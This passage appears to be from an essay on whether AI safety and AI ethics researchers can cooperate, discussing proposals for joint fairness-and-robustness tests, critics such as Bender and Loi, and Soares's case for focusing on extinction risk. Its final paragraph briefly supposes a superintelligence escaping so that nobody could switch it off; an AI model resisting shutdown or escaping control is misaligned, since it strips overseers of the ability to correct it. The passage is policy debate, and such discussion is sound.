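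They conclude that AI safety continues the tradition of making aircraft and medicines safe. But the breadth they found partly reflects how they searched. They looked for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and robustness to bad data is an old engineering problem. They left out the online forums where people who fear extinction publish much of their work, and their search ended in November 2023. Discrimination is not one of the eight types, so their "everyone" includes many engineers but has no obvious place for the rejected job applicant. She still benefits when software works better for people who are rare in its training data.

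Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics researchers to do research together. They recommend tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. Each part needs its own pass mark, because a company could use strong security to make up for bias in a single average score. They also want conferences to require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They suggest that safety researchers who want AI to follow "human values" learn from ethics researchers how to involve the people affected in deciding what those values are. These are the most specific of the four proposals, but nobody has yet shown that they work.

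### Two reasons to refuse

Many critics of existential risk work suspect that cooperation would mean joining an agenda others have already set. Sætra and Danaher report that Emily Bender says people who worry about extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and describes them as powerful latecomers who overlook years of earlier work. Loi and colleagues make the argument in more detail. They say AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but that no violation of rights today can outweigh the numbers in longtermist calculations. They conclude that real dialogue is impossible because "one framework is designed to override the other".

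That is a fair objection to strong longtermism, but it does not apply to people who fear that AI will kill them and their children, or who refuse to trade rights for speculative benefits. Loi and colleagues themselves describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave a society unable to deal with existential threats, which gives both sides a reason to defend those rights. The worry about who sets the agenda is harder to answer, because funders of existential risk work have far more money and the richer partner in a joint project usually chooses the questions.

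Separate budgets would help, and Bristow and colleagues suggest giving each concern its own team within one institution. They add that some critics would cooperate if people worried about extinction admitted that talk of it benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. A few people have already moved partway towards the critics. Bengio, for example, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and one of the ongoing AI harms he lists is the concentration of expertise, power and capital in a small, unrepresentative group, more often white men from the richest countries.

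People who fear extinction have the opposite complaint, that a shared programme would leave out the one thing they think necessary. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, accepts that job losses and bioterrorism are real problems and that measures against them overlap a little with his own. But he thinks work on deepfakes is extremely unlikely to deal with superintelligence by accident. He also considers it dishonest to campaign on lesser issues as a covert way of advancing the greater one, and says that friends who tried this for years achieved nothing that would prevent a superintelligence. He recalls a dinner where people worried about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI wiping everyone out.

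His evidence is anecdotal, and he may underestimate what ordinary regulation could contribute. To enforce his ban, a government would need inspectors, reporting rules and the power to enter data centres, and it might build up all three while regulating present harms. But ordinary regulation mostly corrects mistakes after they happen, which would be too late if a superintelligence had escaped and nobody could switch it off.
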